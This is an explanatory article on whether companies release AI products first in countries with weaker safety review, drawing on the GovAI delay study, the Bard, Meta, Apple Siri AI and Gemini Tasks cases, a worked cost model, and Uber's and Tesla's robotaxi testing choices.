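# Releasing AI systems first in countries with weaker safety review

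## What counts as using the order of countries to avoid a safety review?

A company can release a finished AI product everywhere at once or in some countries before others. Countries differ in how closely they check AI products, so the order of release can determine whose citizens use a product before anyone outside the company has examined it. The worry is that developers choose the order because of these differences, and send early or risky versions to countries with weak checks. The same worry has existed in medicine for decades, because firms choose where to sell a new drug first, seek a certificate for an implant and run clinical trials.

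Google's Gemini Tasks, which carries out errands such as booking a trip or phoning a shop, is an example of such an order. In early December 2026, Google extended it from six countries (Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States) to 184 more markets, but not to Europe. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, attributed Europe's exclusion to privacy rules, though only "ostensibly". The Google vice-president who announced the expansion credited new Gemini models for it and said the company was "hoping to enable it for Europe next". Constantin (2026), in *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth*, noted that Google had given no explanation for excluding Europe in September, when the product was still called Gemini Spark.

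The list of excluded places also doesn't show why they were excluded. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), the June rollout skipped ten places, including Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. By mid-July, only Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) were still excluded. Five countries that had to wait in June were among the first six to get Tasks later in the year.

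A company engages in review avoidance when it chooses the order or place of release to escape or postpone a safety review. This is a form of regulatory arbitrage, the general practice of exploiting differences between legal systems to face lighter rules. Review avoidance is much narrower than staggered release, which means releasing the same product to different countries or groups of people at different times, for any reason. The country that gets the product first is the first-launch country, and the wait elsewhere is the launch lag. Companies usually keep people in other countries out by geoblocking, which means switching a service off for users who appear to be in a given place.

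People often conflate the complaint that people in strict countries get products late or never with the complaint that people in lenient countries serve as test subjects. If a company keeps a chatbot out of Germany because it dislikes German privacy law, Germans lose a product, but Brazilians get exactly what they would have had anyway. The second complaint applies only if the company used Brazil to get around a check.

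Writers on arbitrage are mostly concerned with where companies do their development work. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala recalls merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax, and warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move similarly. He names no developer that has done so. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, but acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Neither argument shows where a company will first sell a product it has already built.

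### The checks a product can meet

The strictest check is pre-market review, in which a regulator or an appointed body must approve a product before anyone may sell or offer it. Software that diagnoses disease often faces such review. In the EU, it generally needs a certificate from a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state appoints to certify products under EU law.

A lighter rule requires the developer to notify an authority or publish something, such as a risk assessment or an accident report, but not to wait for permission. Under data-protection law, no official approves the product in advance, but a regulator who thinks a company has misused personal data can investigate it, fine it or order it to stop. A company may hold back a launch just because of that risk. Some places have no checks at all.

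Most countries do not require approval for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The best evidence is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no leading developer. The researchers found 136 provisions on testing and verification, six of which are binding law. Two of the six, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model (the paper's abstract credits only the EU). Article 55 requires developers to test their most powerful models but does not require an outside tester. Britain's AI Security Institute examines the models that companies choose to submit and has no statutory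 mandate. The researchers found nothing relevant in South Africa, where the government had withdrawn a draft national policy in April 2026.

The sample leaves out the United States and China, and Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They also coded texts rather than conduct, which matters in Japan, where one of their interviewees said companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

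For a chatbot or an agent, then, "weaker review" usually means weaker privacy, medical or consumer law. It seldom means that only one of the countries tests models for danger. According to Euronews (2026), companies most often blame late European launches on data-protection rules, the AI Act, and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Those laws may not have caused the delays. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined eight years of releases in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* and found that data protection was the main legal barrier. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of that period.

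Some of these laws have little to do with safety. Constantin reports that Apple is keeping its rebuilt Siri assistant out of the EU, and that Apple blames a demand that rival assistants get the same access to the phone's system as Siri. A company that stays out for that reason is not avoiding a safety review, whether or not its complaint is justified.

### Four reasons for a staggered release

A company may release a product first in a lenient country to avoid review, because nobody there will examine it, or not until later. Or it may intend to pass the strict country's checks, need some months to do so, and sell elsewhere in the meantime. The two cases look the same from outside for as long as the wait lasts. They differ in whether the company spends those months filing papers, answering the regulator's questions and changing the product, and in whether it would be willing to submit the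 version it sells abroad.

Commercial and technical limits explain other gaps. The company may lack computing power for more users, or the model may handle the local language badly. Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) describes a preview of a feature much like Tasks, limited to a few Pixel and Samsung Galaxy phones and starting in the United States and South Korea. South Korea is Samsung's home, but it also has one of the two binding testing duties that Schwab and colleagues found apply to model builders, so a prediction based on the strictness of AI law would have put it near the end of the release order.

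Governments can also impose the gap for reasons of national security. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull two of its models. One of them, Mythos, was on trusted access, which means it was released only to selected, vetted organisations. A developer can restrict a model further through internal deployment, where only its own staff and systems use it, so there is no order of countries at that stage.

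GovAI found 68 late or missing European and British releases. It tentatively attributes 56 of them to regulation and nine to compute, language or readiness. This breakdown helps separate legal causes from practical ones, but it doesn't distinguish avoiding review from waiting to comply, because both count as regulatory.

### A three-part test

A staggered release amounts to review avoidance when three things hold together:

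1. Review differs between the places.
2. The riskier product, or the earlier version of the same product, goes to the lenient place.
3. There is evidence that escaping review was a reason for the order.

Differences in review are easy to find, so the other two conditions decide most cases. The second is hard to judge because accident records can mislead. If products that launch first in a lenient country turn out more dangerous, firms may have sent their riskier products there, which is a selection effect. Or the products may have been equally risky everywhere, and later countries were safer because use in the earlier ones had exposed the faults. This learning effect can arise even when no firm meant to avoid review.

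Evidence of motive might be an internal memo, a statement to investors, or an application that a company withdrew when the regulator's questions became difficult. A pattern across many products could also count as evidence, if they tend to launch first where review is weaker, even after allowing for market size, language and price. Avoiding review need not be the company's only motive. Requiring evidence of motive is still demanding and will miss some real cases, because companies have every incentive not to put that motive in writing.

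Gemini Tasks does not count as using the order of countries to avoid a safety review. Privacy law in Europe is stricter than in many of the 184 markets, although Nigeria is an odd entry on the July list, since Schwab and colleagues found only draft rules on general-purpose AI there. An early version was released elsewhere first, and it was a substantial product that could act through saved passwords and logged-in accounts with the user's permission, though payments needed human approval. But there is no evidence that Google chose the order to escape a review, and its stated reason for the December expansion was technical.

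In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study a related idea called "avoision", which is conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Under their criteria, the conduct must obey the letter of the law, run against its purpose, and make economic sense for the firm. In their farming example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. An AI company could try something similar by running its model abroad and having a person there turn the output into a decision that affects Europeans. It could then argue that it had avoided "placing on the market", the EU's legal term for first making a product available in the Union, which triggers most duties on its maker. The drafters of the AI Act anticipated part of this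 and extended the Act to some output from abroad. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act so far, and they base much of their case on older examples such as the seeds.

Review avoidance can occur without avoision when the people at risk live outside the Union, because the AI Act exists to protect people in the Union. A company might sell an unexamined product in Kenya, watch what goes wrong, and bring it to Europe only once it meets every European rule. That company has respected both the letter and the purpose of the Act, so there is no avoision. But Kenyans have still used an unexamined product, and if the company chose Kenya because it could sell the product there unexamined, the case meets the three-part test.

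### Regulators and firms as players in a game

Why would a company do this, and when would it decide against it? In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI rule-making as a game in which governments and companies take turns. The article summarizes the game within one country as follows:

1. The government decides whether to regulate. If it does not, companies operate freely and citizens carry the risk.
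2. If it does, each company decides whether to comply or to evade the rules.
3. If companies evade, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. A company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market, or decline to enter it.

A company choosing at the second step has to guess how the government will respond at the third. Evasion is attractive when the government lacks the skill or the will to respond, and compliance is attractive when evasion costs more or the company fears it will bring harsher rules later. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, against fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company therefore has reason to look for a way around the rules, and a stronger reason to make sure that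 way is legal. As examples of leaving, Lancieri and colleagues mention Google's and Meta's departure from China over its censorship laws and their refusal to launch some products in Europe.

The outcome between countries depends on how much evasion governments will tolerate. They may leave their differences in place or harmonise their rules, for example through mutual recognition, where one country accepts another's approval or test results in place of its own. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as the EU did with Apple's charging sockets, or each country may insist on its own regime whatever the consequences. Lancieri and two co-authors describe this as a choice between the risk of arbitrage and the risk of fragmentation, and they expect a good deal of fragmentation. If they are right, the differences in review that make avoidance possible will last.

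Their game does not model time, however, so it cannot show what delaying a release is worth. In the game, a company is either in a market or out of it, whereas a staggered release is closer to a withdrawal with an end date.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company would earn 10 a month from selling a new AI product in a lenient country and 30 a month in a strict one. The strict country's review takes six months. The company can launch in both countries when the review ends, or launch in the lenient country at once.

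Launching at once in the lenient country gives the company six extra months of sales there, worth 6 × 10 = 60. But if the product causes a serious incident in those six months, the strict country's regulator will hear of it and close its market to the company for 24 months, at a cost of 24 × 30 = 720. If the chance of such an incident is *p*, going first is worth 60 − 720*p* to the company, which is positive only when *p* is below 60/720, or about 8%.

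This assumes that the company cares only about average earnings, that it keeps the 60 even if the incident happens, and that waiting for the review would have prevented the incident. Changing one figure at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Gain from going first | Loss if an incident occurs | Going first pays if the chance is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 720 | 8.3% |
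| Strict review takes 12 months | 120 | 720 | 16.7% |
| Strict market closes for only 6 months | 60 | 180 | 33.3% |
| Lenient market earns 1 a month | 6 | 720 | 0.8% |
| Early use shortens the strict review by a month | 90 | 720 | 12.5% |

Companies are more tempted to release first in a country with weaker review when the stricter country's review is slow or its regulator pays little attention to accidents abroad. A company that could lose a rich, strict market has reason not to take risks in a small, poor country. If it never intended to enter the strict market, it has nothing to lose there, so this deterrent disappears.

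A company that is honestly waiting to comply earns the same 60 as one that is glad to escape scrutiny for half a year, so the test requires separate evidence of the company's motive.

It also counts only the company's own money. If the chance of an incident is 5%, going first is worth 60 − 36 = 24 to the company. If the incident would do 1,000 worth of harm to people in the lenient country, their expected loss is 50, about twice the company's gain. The company has no financial reason to count that loss unless local courts would make it pay. Users there also gain from having the product six months sooner, and for a useful product that could outweigh the risk. But the people who benefit may not be the people who get hurt, and an incident can injure bystanders who never used the product.

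## How often do AI models reach some countries late, and why?

Most new AI models become available in Europe as soon as they do in the United States. GovAI compared 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, using the American launch as the baseline. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the United Kingdom.

Meta was late most often, with about 26% of its releases delayed or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. The 11% average includes Meta, so the rate for the other three companies together was lower. All four face the same European laws, so the laws alone can't explain the difference. The laws seem to affect some products more than others. The researchers found greater barriers for models that handle images, sound or live video than for text models, and the main legal difficulty was training on personal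 data. Meta trains its models partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, which may account for some of its higher rate.

Europeans have seldom had to wait for the best model of the day. Britain has never received the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by their benchmark results, later than other countries. The EU waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in the spring of 2024, while that model led the index. But European developers could use the model from the first day through its API, which lets other companies' software call it. A German company could sell Germans a service built on Claude 3 Opus before they could use Anthropic's own web app. A business that uses an API takes on much of the responsibility for its customers' personal data, which may be why Anthropic could open the API sooner.

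Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, every publicly released model in the data reached the EU and the UK on time. GovAI suggests two explanations: the companies have turned from research groups into businesses with compliance departments and more reason to sell widely, and regulators have clarified how data-protection law applies to language models. If the second is right, better guidance can shorten delays without any change in the law, but the figures do not show how much each explanation contributed. The 2026 figure also excludes several models released only under trusted access, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber.

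The study counts 68 delays and non-releases. This is roughly the sum of 11% of the 375 releases for the EU (about 41) and 7% for the UK (about 26), so a model that came late to both markets counts twice. The number of different models affected is between about 41, if every model that was late in the UK was also late in the EU, and 68, if none was. Counting each release once per market gives 750 cases, of which about 9% were delays or non-releases.

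### How the researchers assigned causes

The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each case, though a case may have had other causes too. Of the 68 cases, 56 (82%) were regulatory, nine (13%) were practical, and three were neither.

Regulation would remain the majority cause unless the researchers had wrongly blamed it in at least 22 of the 56 cases. That many random mistakes are unlikely. A shared bias is more plausible, because public information about a missing product comes largely from the company's statements and news reports that repeat them, and a company would rather blame a regulator than admit its product was not ready.

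This problem affects the comparison between the EU and the UK less. Both have much the same data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept after Brexit. Yet about 15 more releases were late or missing in the EU than in the UK. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and to slower guidance on how the law applies to training and running language models. If GovAI is right, the way regulators apply a law can affect releases as much as the law's text does. Britain's use of English could also explain some of the gap, but probably not much, since language was only one of the reasons behind those nine non-regulatory cases.

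Markeviciute opens *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* by claiming that the rules are "stalling AI adoption", but the researchers measured when models became available, not how many people or firms used them. In *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, Figueiredo (2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcing the AI Act could create barriers later. The Act's duties on general-purpose models were to become enforceable only in August 2026, after the study's data ended, so the study can't show how companies behave when they risk a fine under the Act.

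### The limits of the count

All four companies are American. The United States has no general federal privacy law, which makes it the more lenient market in this comparison, but the companies might launch at home first whatever the law was. Separating the two explanations would require data on companies based somewhere stricter, such as the French developer Mistral, or on the order in which American companies enter foreign countries.

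Because the study uses an American baseline, it also can't record the conduct most relevant here, such as a company trying out a model in Kenya or the Philippines before launching it at home. The study covers three rich markets, and companies might treat poorer ones differently.

The study counts models, not the features companies build on them. Europeans may get a model the day it launches in America but still wait months for the assistant that uses it to read their mail. Apple, which has held back two generations of its assistant, isn't among the four companies. The rates also give equal weight to a model that arrived a few weeks late and one that never arrived.

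The researchers also did not measure whether the late models were more dangerous than those released on time, or whether the companies made the late models safer before launching them in Europe. The 11% figure therefore can't show whether there was a selection effect or a learning effect.

### Bard, Llama and Apple Intelligence

Individual cases show more of what companies did with the time. The table gives some of the best-known delays in the EU.

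| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Law or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Google named no law; Ireland's regulator raised data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 4 models | April 2025 | Licence excludes EU developers | None in the licence; Meta had earlier complained of unpredictable regulation |
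| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones | September 2026 | No launch announced by mid-November 2026 | Digital Markets Act |

Bard is the closest example of a product that had to wait for a review. Google opened it to users in the US and UK in March 2023 and to about 180 countries in May, but not to the EU. In June it told Ireland's data-protection authority, which supervises Google for the EU, that it planned to launch Bard in the EU within days. The authority replied that it had not yet seen Google's assessment of the risks to people's data, and Google postponed the launch. Google released Bard in the EU in July, after giving users more information and more control over their data and promising the authority a further report after three months.

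By then, people in 180 countries had used a version of Bard that the Irish authority had not yet examined. But Google answered the authority's questions and changed the product, so it appears to have launched elsewhere while it prepared to comply. Britain doesn't fit this explanation well, because it had nearly the same law as the EU and got Bard on the first day.

Meta delayed its AI assistant in Europe because of a dispute over training data. In June 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked it to pause plans to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta complied, but said that without this data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant, so it would not launch Meta AI there for the time being. British users got the assistant in October 2024, five months before users in the EU.

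In 2024, Meta said it would keep models that handle both images and text out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Llama 4 is a set of such models, which Meta lets others download and run themselves. Its terms deny a licence to individuals who live in the EU and companies based there. The ban has no end date, but it exempts people who only use a product that contains Llama 4. A Spanish company may not build a chatbot that runs on Llama 4, but people in Spain may use one built by an American company, so the ban doesn't add to whatever protection European law was meant to give them.

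Apple Intelligence, a group of AI features for writing, summarising and making images, launched late on iPhones in Europe. Apple attributed the delay to uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act (DMA). *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) recounts that European iPhones got the features the following spring. Apple was therefore able to launch under the DMA, which was still in force, within about half a year.

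### The dispute over Siri AI

Apple gave the same explanation on 8 June 2026, when it presented Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with that year's software, and gave no date. Apple said the European Commission's reading of the duty to give rival assistants equal access would let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases and act across every app without the user's continuing control. It pointed to security researchers who had hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

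Apple had proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would let rival assistants safely access the functions Siri AI uses. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months.

The European Commission denies in its *EU Citizens Q&A* that the DMA stopped the launch. The Act requires only that rivals get equivalent access, subject to the user's consent, and the Commission writes that Apple offered no concrete way to provide it "beyond asking for an exemption from the law of 18+ months". The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, compared this request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit, as quoted in Chan (2026), *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*.

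Apple and the Commission agree that Siri AI would have been on European phones for up to 18 months before its rivals had full access. Apple regards that as a careful introduction, while the Commission regards it as a head start in a new market. Outsiders can't tell whether Apple needed the time for security, because neither side has published the technical proposals in enough detail.

Europeans can already use Siri AI on a Mac. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the DMA's duty does not extend to macOS. The company, assistant, users, data-protection law and AI Act are the same for Macs and phones. *Siri AI* (Aymeric, 2026) reports that the assistant answers in French on Macs sold in Europe, so language isn't the obstacle either. That leaves the DMA as the one obvious legal difference, and few other delays isolate a single law so well. The DMA isn't a safety law, though, and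 Apple complains that obeying it would make phones less safe.

Apple may also have a tactical motive. Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers the company, suspects that it is counting on frustrated customers to put pressure on the Commission. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports this view but notes that Apple has not confirmed it. The Mac launch doesn't settle the matter, because Apple would hold back the iPhone version and release the Mac one whether it wanted to pressure the Commission or could not comply.

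Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the matter by video on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both sides found the talks "constructive", but the launch stayed blocked. Apple released its new software on 14 September, according to its *Archive* of announcements. In early October, Gurman thought Europeans would have to wait at least five more months. A list of Apple announcements from late October to 18 November includes no European launch.

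People in China are waiting too, Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*. The DMA can't be the reason there. China requires a security assessment and a registration before a company may open a chatbot to the public, so it would be a better place than the EU to look for products that a pre-market review has delayed.

### Other delays since June 2026

The DMA, as well as privacy law, may be keeping Google's Gemini Tasks out of Europe. In January 2026 the European Commission began proceedings to specify how Google must open its Android phone system to rival AI services. Draft measures in April would let those rivals send an email, order food or share a photo through the apps on a user's phone. Gemini Tasks is useful because it can do much the same things, and Google might hesitate to launch it in the EU if it then had to share these abilities with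 competitors. This is a guess, as Google has not given this reason.

The American government has also delayed access abroad, for reasons unrelated to European privacy law. It led OpenAI to confine the first limited release of GPT-5.6 to the United States, a restriction that AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported in June. It also cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5.

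Meta announced its Muse Wonder model in October. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that the company had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, the files that let others run it, and that this choice determines how Meta files in Europe. The AI Act places lighter duties on openly published models, so Meta has reason to consider the Act when deciding how to release a model, as well as where.

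### Who is to blame for the wait?

One interpretation of these delays is that European rules deprive Europeans of useful products. A commentary in Fortune (2025) describes an innovation gap, citing the late launches of Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. Its most recent example was Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which Europeans still lacked in January 2025 but got about six weeks later. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, makes the argument more carefully. He told Markeviciute that policymakers should count delayed access among the drawbacks when they design and apply AI rules.

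Delaying a model's release in one country may do little for safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that overly strict British rules could deny people the benefits of AI "without reducing global risks significantly". If a company withholds a model from Britain, someone abroad can still use it to attack a British hospital's computers. But the study also warns that if Britain does nothing, it will have few tools to protect its citizens from harm.

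The other reading is that companies finish products before they can comply with laws they have known about for years. The GDPR has applied since 2018, long before any of these assistants existed. On this view, Bard was late because Google had not shown the Irish authority its paperwork, and a company that had prepared for European law from the start would have launched everywhere at the same time. The European Commission takes this position in general terms, saying that gatekeepers (the large platforms that the DMA covers) must find a way to both launch their features and comply. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the Commission answers Apple's accusation by arguing that Apple wanted its own assistant on the market before it allowed real competition.

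Both sides accept that the law made a launch more costly and that the company then chose to wait. They disagree about whether the company could have complied by launch day at a reasonable cost. For Claude 3 Opus, the company plainly could have complied in part, since the API launched on time. Apple also had good warning, because the Commission brought the iPhone's operating system under the DMA in September 2023 and Apple had already delayed Apple Intelligence once.

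On the other hand, a law can be in place for years before companies know how it applies to a new kind of product. The Commission was still drafting the details of AI access to Android in April 2026, two months before Apple presented Siri AI, and data-protection authorities spent years working out whether companies could train models on public posts. A company could know in 2023 that it would have to share access to its phones and still not know what that would require for an agent that spends the user's money. Delays fell as data-protection guidance improved, which fits the view that uncertainty caused many of them, but fits equally well with companies having learned to prepare.

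## Have riskier AI products gone first to places with weaker rules?

Individual cases can sometimes show whether people outside Europe were harmed and why a company chose the places it did, which a count of late European releases can't. Of the five strong candidates, only Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona meet all three parts of the test. The other four are OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, the image tools of the chatbot Grok, Chinese apps that launch abroad first, and political campaign tools in Nigeria and Kenya.

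### Uber's move to Arizona

In mid-December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving prototypes in San Francisco with an employee behind each wheel. California required a permit for such tests, and Uber would not apply for one. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*, the company argued that the rule covered only cars that could drive without anyone controlling or monitoring them, which its prototypes could not yet do. California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars on 21 December. Within two days the cars were on their way to Arizona. Twenty other companies, including Google and Tesla, were following California's rules (Etehad, 2016, *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*).

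The permit would not have delayed Uber for long. The California DMV said it could issue one less than 72 hours after receiving a completed application (The Register, *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona*, 2016). Uber got a Californian permit in March 2017, so it could evidently meet the conditions. It seems to have objected to needing permission at all, or to the duties that came with the permit.

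Arizona presented its lack of rules as an attraction. Its transport department announced that the state was ideal for testing self-driving cars because there were "no special permits or licensing required", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars*. The governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber and accused California of holding back innovation with bureaucracy.

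On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars, a modified Volvo, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings twenty months later. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes several safeguards that failed or that Uber had removed:

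- The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
- Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only soften a crash and not prevent it.
- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, because its radar interfered with Uber's.
- In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.
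- The remaining operator was looking at her phone, and although cameras inside the car recorded such behaviour, Uber rarely checked the footage.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and "insufficient oversight" by Arizona's transport department.

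When Uber arrived, Arizona required only that somebody, inside or outside the car, be able to direct it if necessary. Companies did not have to apply, so Uber gave the state no document explaining how it supervised its operators. On 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, the governor issued a new order requiring a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside, though the state had no way to verify these statements. Uber did not have to submit one because its cars always carried an operator.

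It's less clear that California's permit would have saved the woman's life. The main conditions listed by the NTSB included operator training, active monitoring of the car, earlier tests on closed courses, and reports on crashes and on how often the automated system disengaged. They did not include a second operator. Uber already trained its operators and forbade them to use phones while driving. Pennsylvania's guidance, issued four months after the crash and influenced by it, came closer to addressing what went wrong in Tempe. It called for either a second operator or specially trained single operators at speeds above 25 mph. Uber had also been testing in Pittsburgh before the crash, when Pennsylvania had no guidance either. According to the NTSB, nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules of this kind make testing safer.

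People elsewhere benefited from what Uber learned after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber restored the second operator, kept the Volvo's built-in emergency braking active and rewrote the software to allow for people crossing the road away from junctions. In a simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the pedestrian. When tests resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018, the cars ran at no more than 25 mph.

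The case passes the test because California required a permit and Arizona did not, and Uber moved the prototypes California had barred to Arizona after publicly refusing to apply for one. It is limited evidence about AI releases in general, because these were prototypes on trial rather than a finished product, and both states were in the same country. Uber could therefore move its fleet by truck in a day or so without learning a new language or legal system.

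### Where driverless cars run in 2026

States still differ widely in what they require before a company can carry passengers in driverless cars. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) describes governments hurrying to add their own rules, including a New Jersey bill that would effectively ban Tesla's cars because they rely only on cameras.

| State | What a company needs for a driverless service |
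|---|---|
| California | Permits in stages, from tests with a safety driver to tests without one to commercial use, with 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars; a structured safety case; approval from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers |
| Texas | A state authorisation, compulsory since 28 May 2026, for which the company certifies that it meets the requirements |
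| Arizona | A written statement to the transport department and a plan for dealing with the police |

California adopted its mileage requirement in April 2026 (Mishra, 2026). The safety case is a document in which the maker argues that its hardware, software and operations are safe (Automotive Fleet). Texas has begun enforcing its requirements for commercial automated vehicles, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), and The Dallas Express lists what applicants there certify about themselves. Arizona's terms are in the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, part of a 2021 law that made much of the governor's 2018 order permanent.

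After Uber, Tesla is the most obvious case. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Tesla had just over 200 cars without safety drivers, all in Texas and Florida. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had more than 4,000 in 14 cities. Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found that Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year running, and had applied for nothing beyond an entry-level permit, although Elon Musk, its chief executive, has often blamed the state's regulators for the lack of a Tesla robotaxi service there. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised California's Department of Motor Vehicles, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not".

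Tesla objected to California's test-mileage requirement while the state was drafting it, and ran its service where no such requirement existed. A company merely waiting for California would have been collecting test miles there instead, so this is decent circumstantial evidence that Tesla was avoiding review. However, the service began in Austin, where Tesla has its headquarters, so the company had an ordinary reason to start there. Musk has also said that the company is moving slowly out of caution. If its cars aren't yet good enough to pass in California, Tesla could be both avoiding review and being cautious.

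Waymo also launched first in a state with weaker rules, but it was working through California's system at the same time. It offered the public driverless rides near Phoenix in 2020, three years before it could charge for them in California. Reuters counts more than 13 million test miles and seven separate approvals between 2014 and 2023. Because both companies went to a lenient state first, the difference between them appears only in their permit records, not in their launch dates.

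California's stricter system has not stopped Waymo from growing there. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the state cleared the company to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego. The California State Assembly cites federal figures of 1,352 reported crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These counts mostly reflect where the cars drive, so they are weak evidence of which state's rules work better.

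A strict regulator can also protect people outside its territory. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into roadworks. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market it serves. Texans and Arizonans therefore benefited from a decision their own states had not made. Waymo extended the pause beyond California voluntarily, and a company with no business in California would have had less reason to pause its rides elsewhere.

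### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot for medical questions, to a small group of early users in January 2026. Subscribers and free users could join a waiting list unless they lived in the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* presents it as help with everyday health questions and says it is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. In Europe, the purpose a maker states for its software largely determines whether the software counts as a medical device and needs a certificate.

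Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributes the exclusion to local regulations that "require additional compliance measures", and Euronews also cites stronger health and data rules. Protection in the United States is weaker. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Axios that the American health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers only certain organisations, such as hospitals and insurers. It may not cover a technology company that receives a patient's records.

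Review, or at least legal scrutiny, is stricter in some of these places than in others, and an early version went to the more lenient ones. It is less clear whether Europeans escaped a danger, since they could already ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms. OpenAI describes Health as better protected for such questions because it keeps those conversations separate and does not use them to train its main models. In that respect, Europeans were left with the less protected product. The feature with the greatest privacy risk, a link to a user's medical records, was available only in the United States. Weak privacy law could explain that, but a tool built to read American hospital records also has little use elsewhere.

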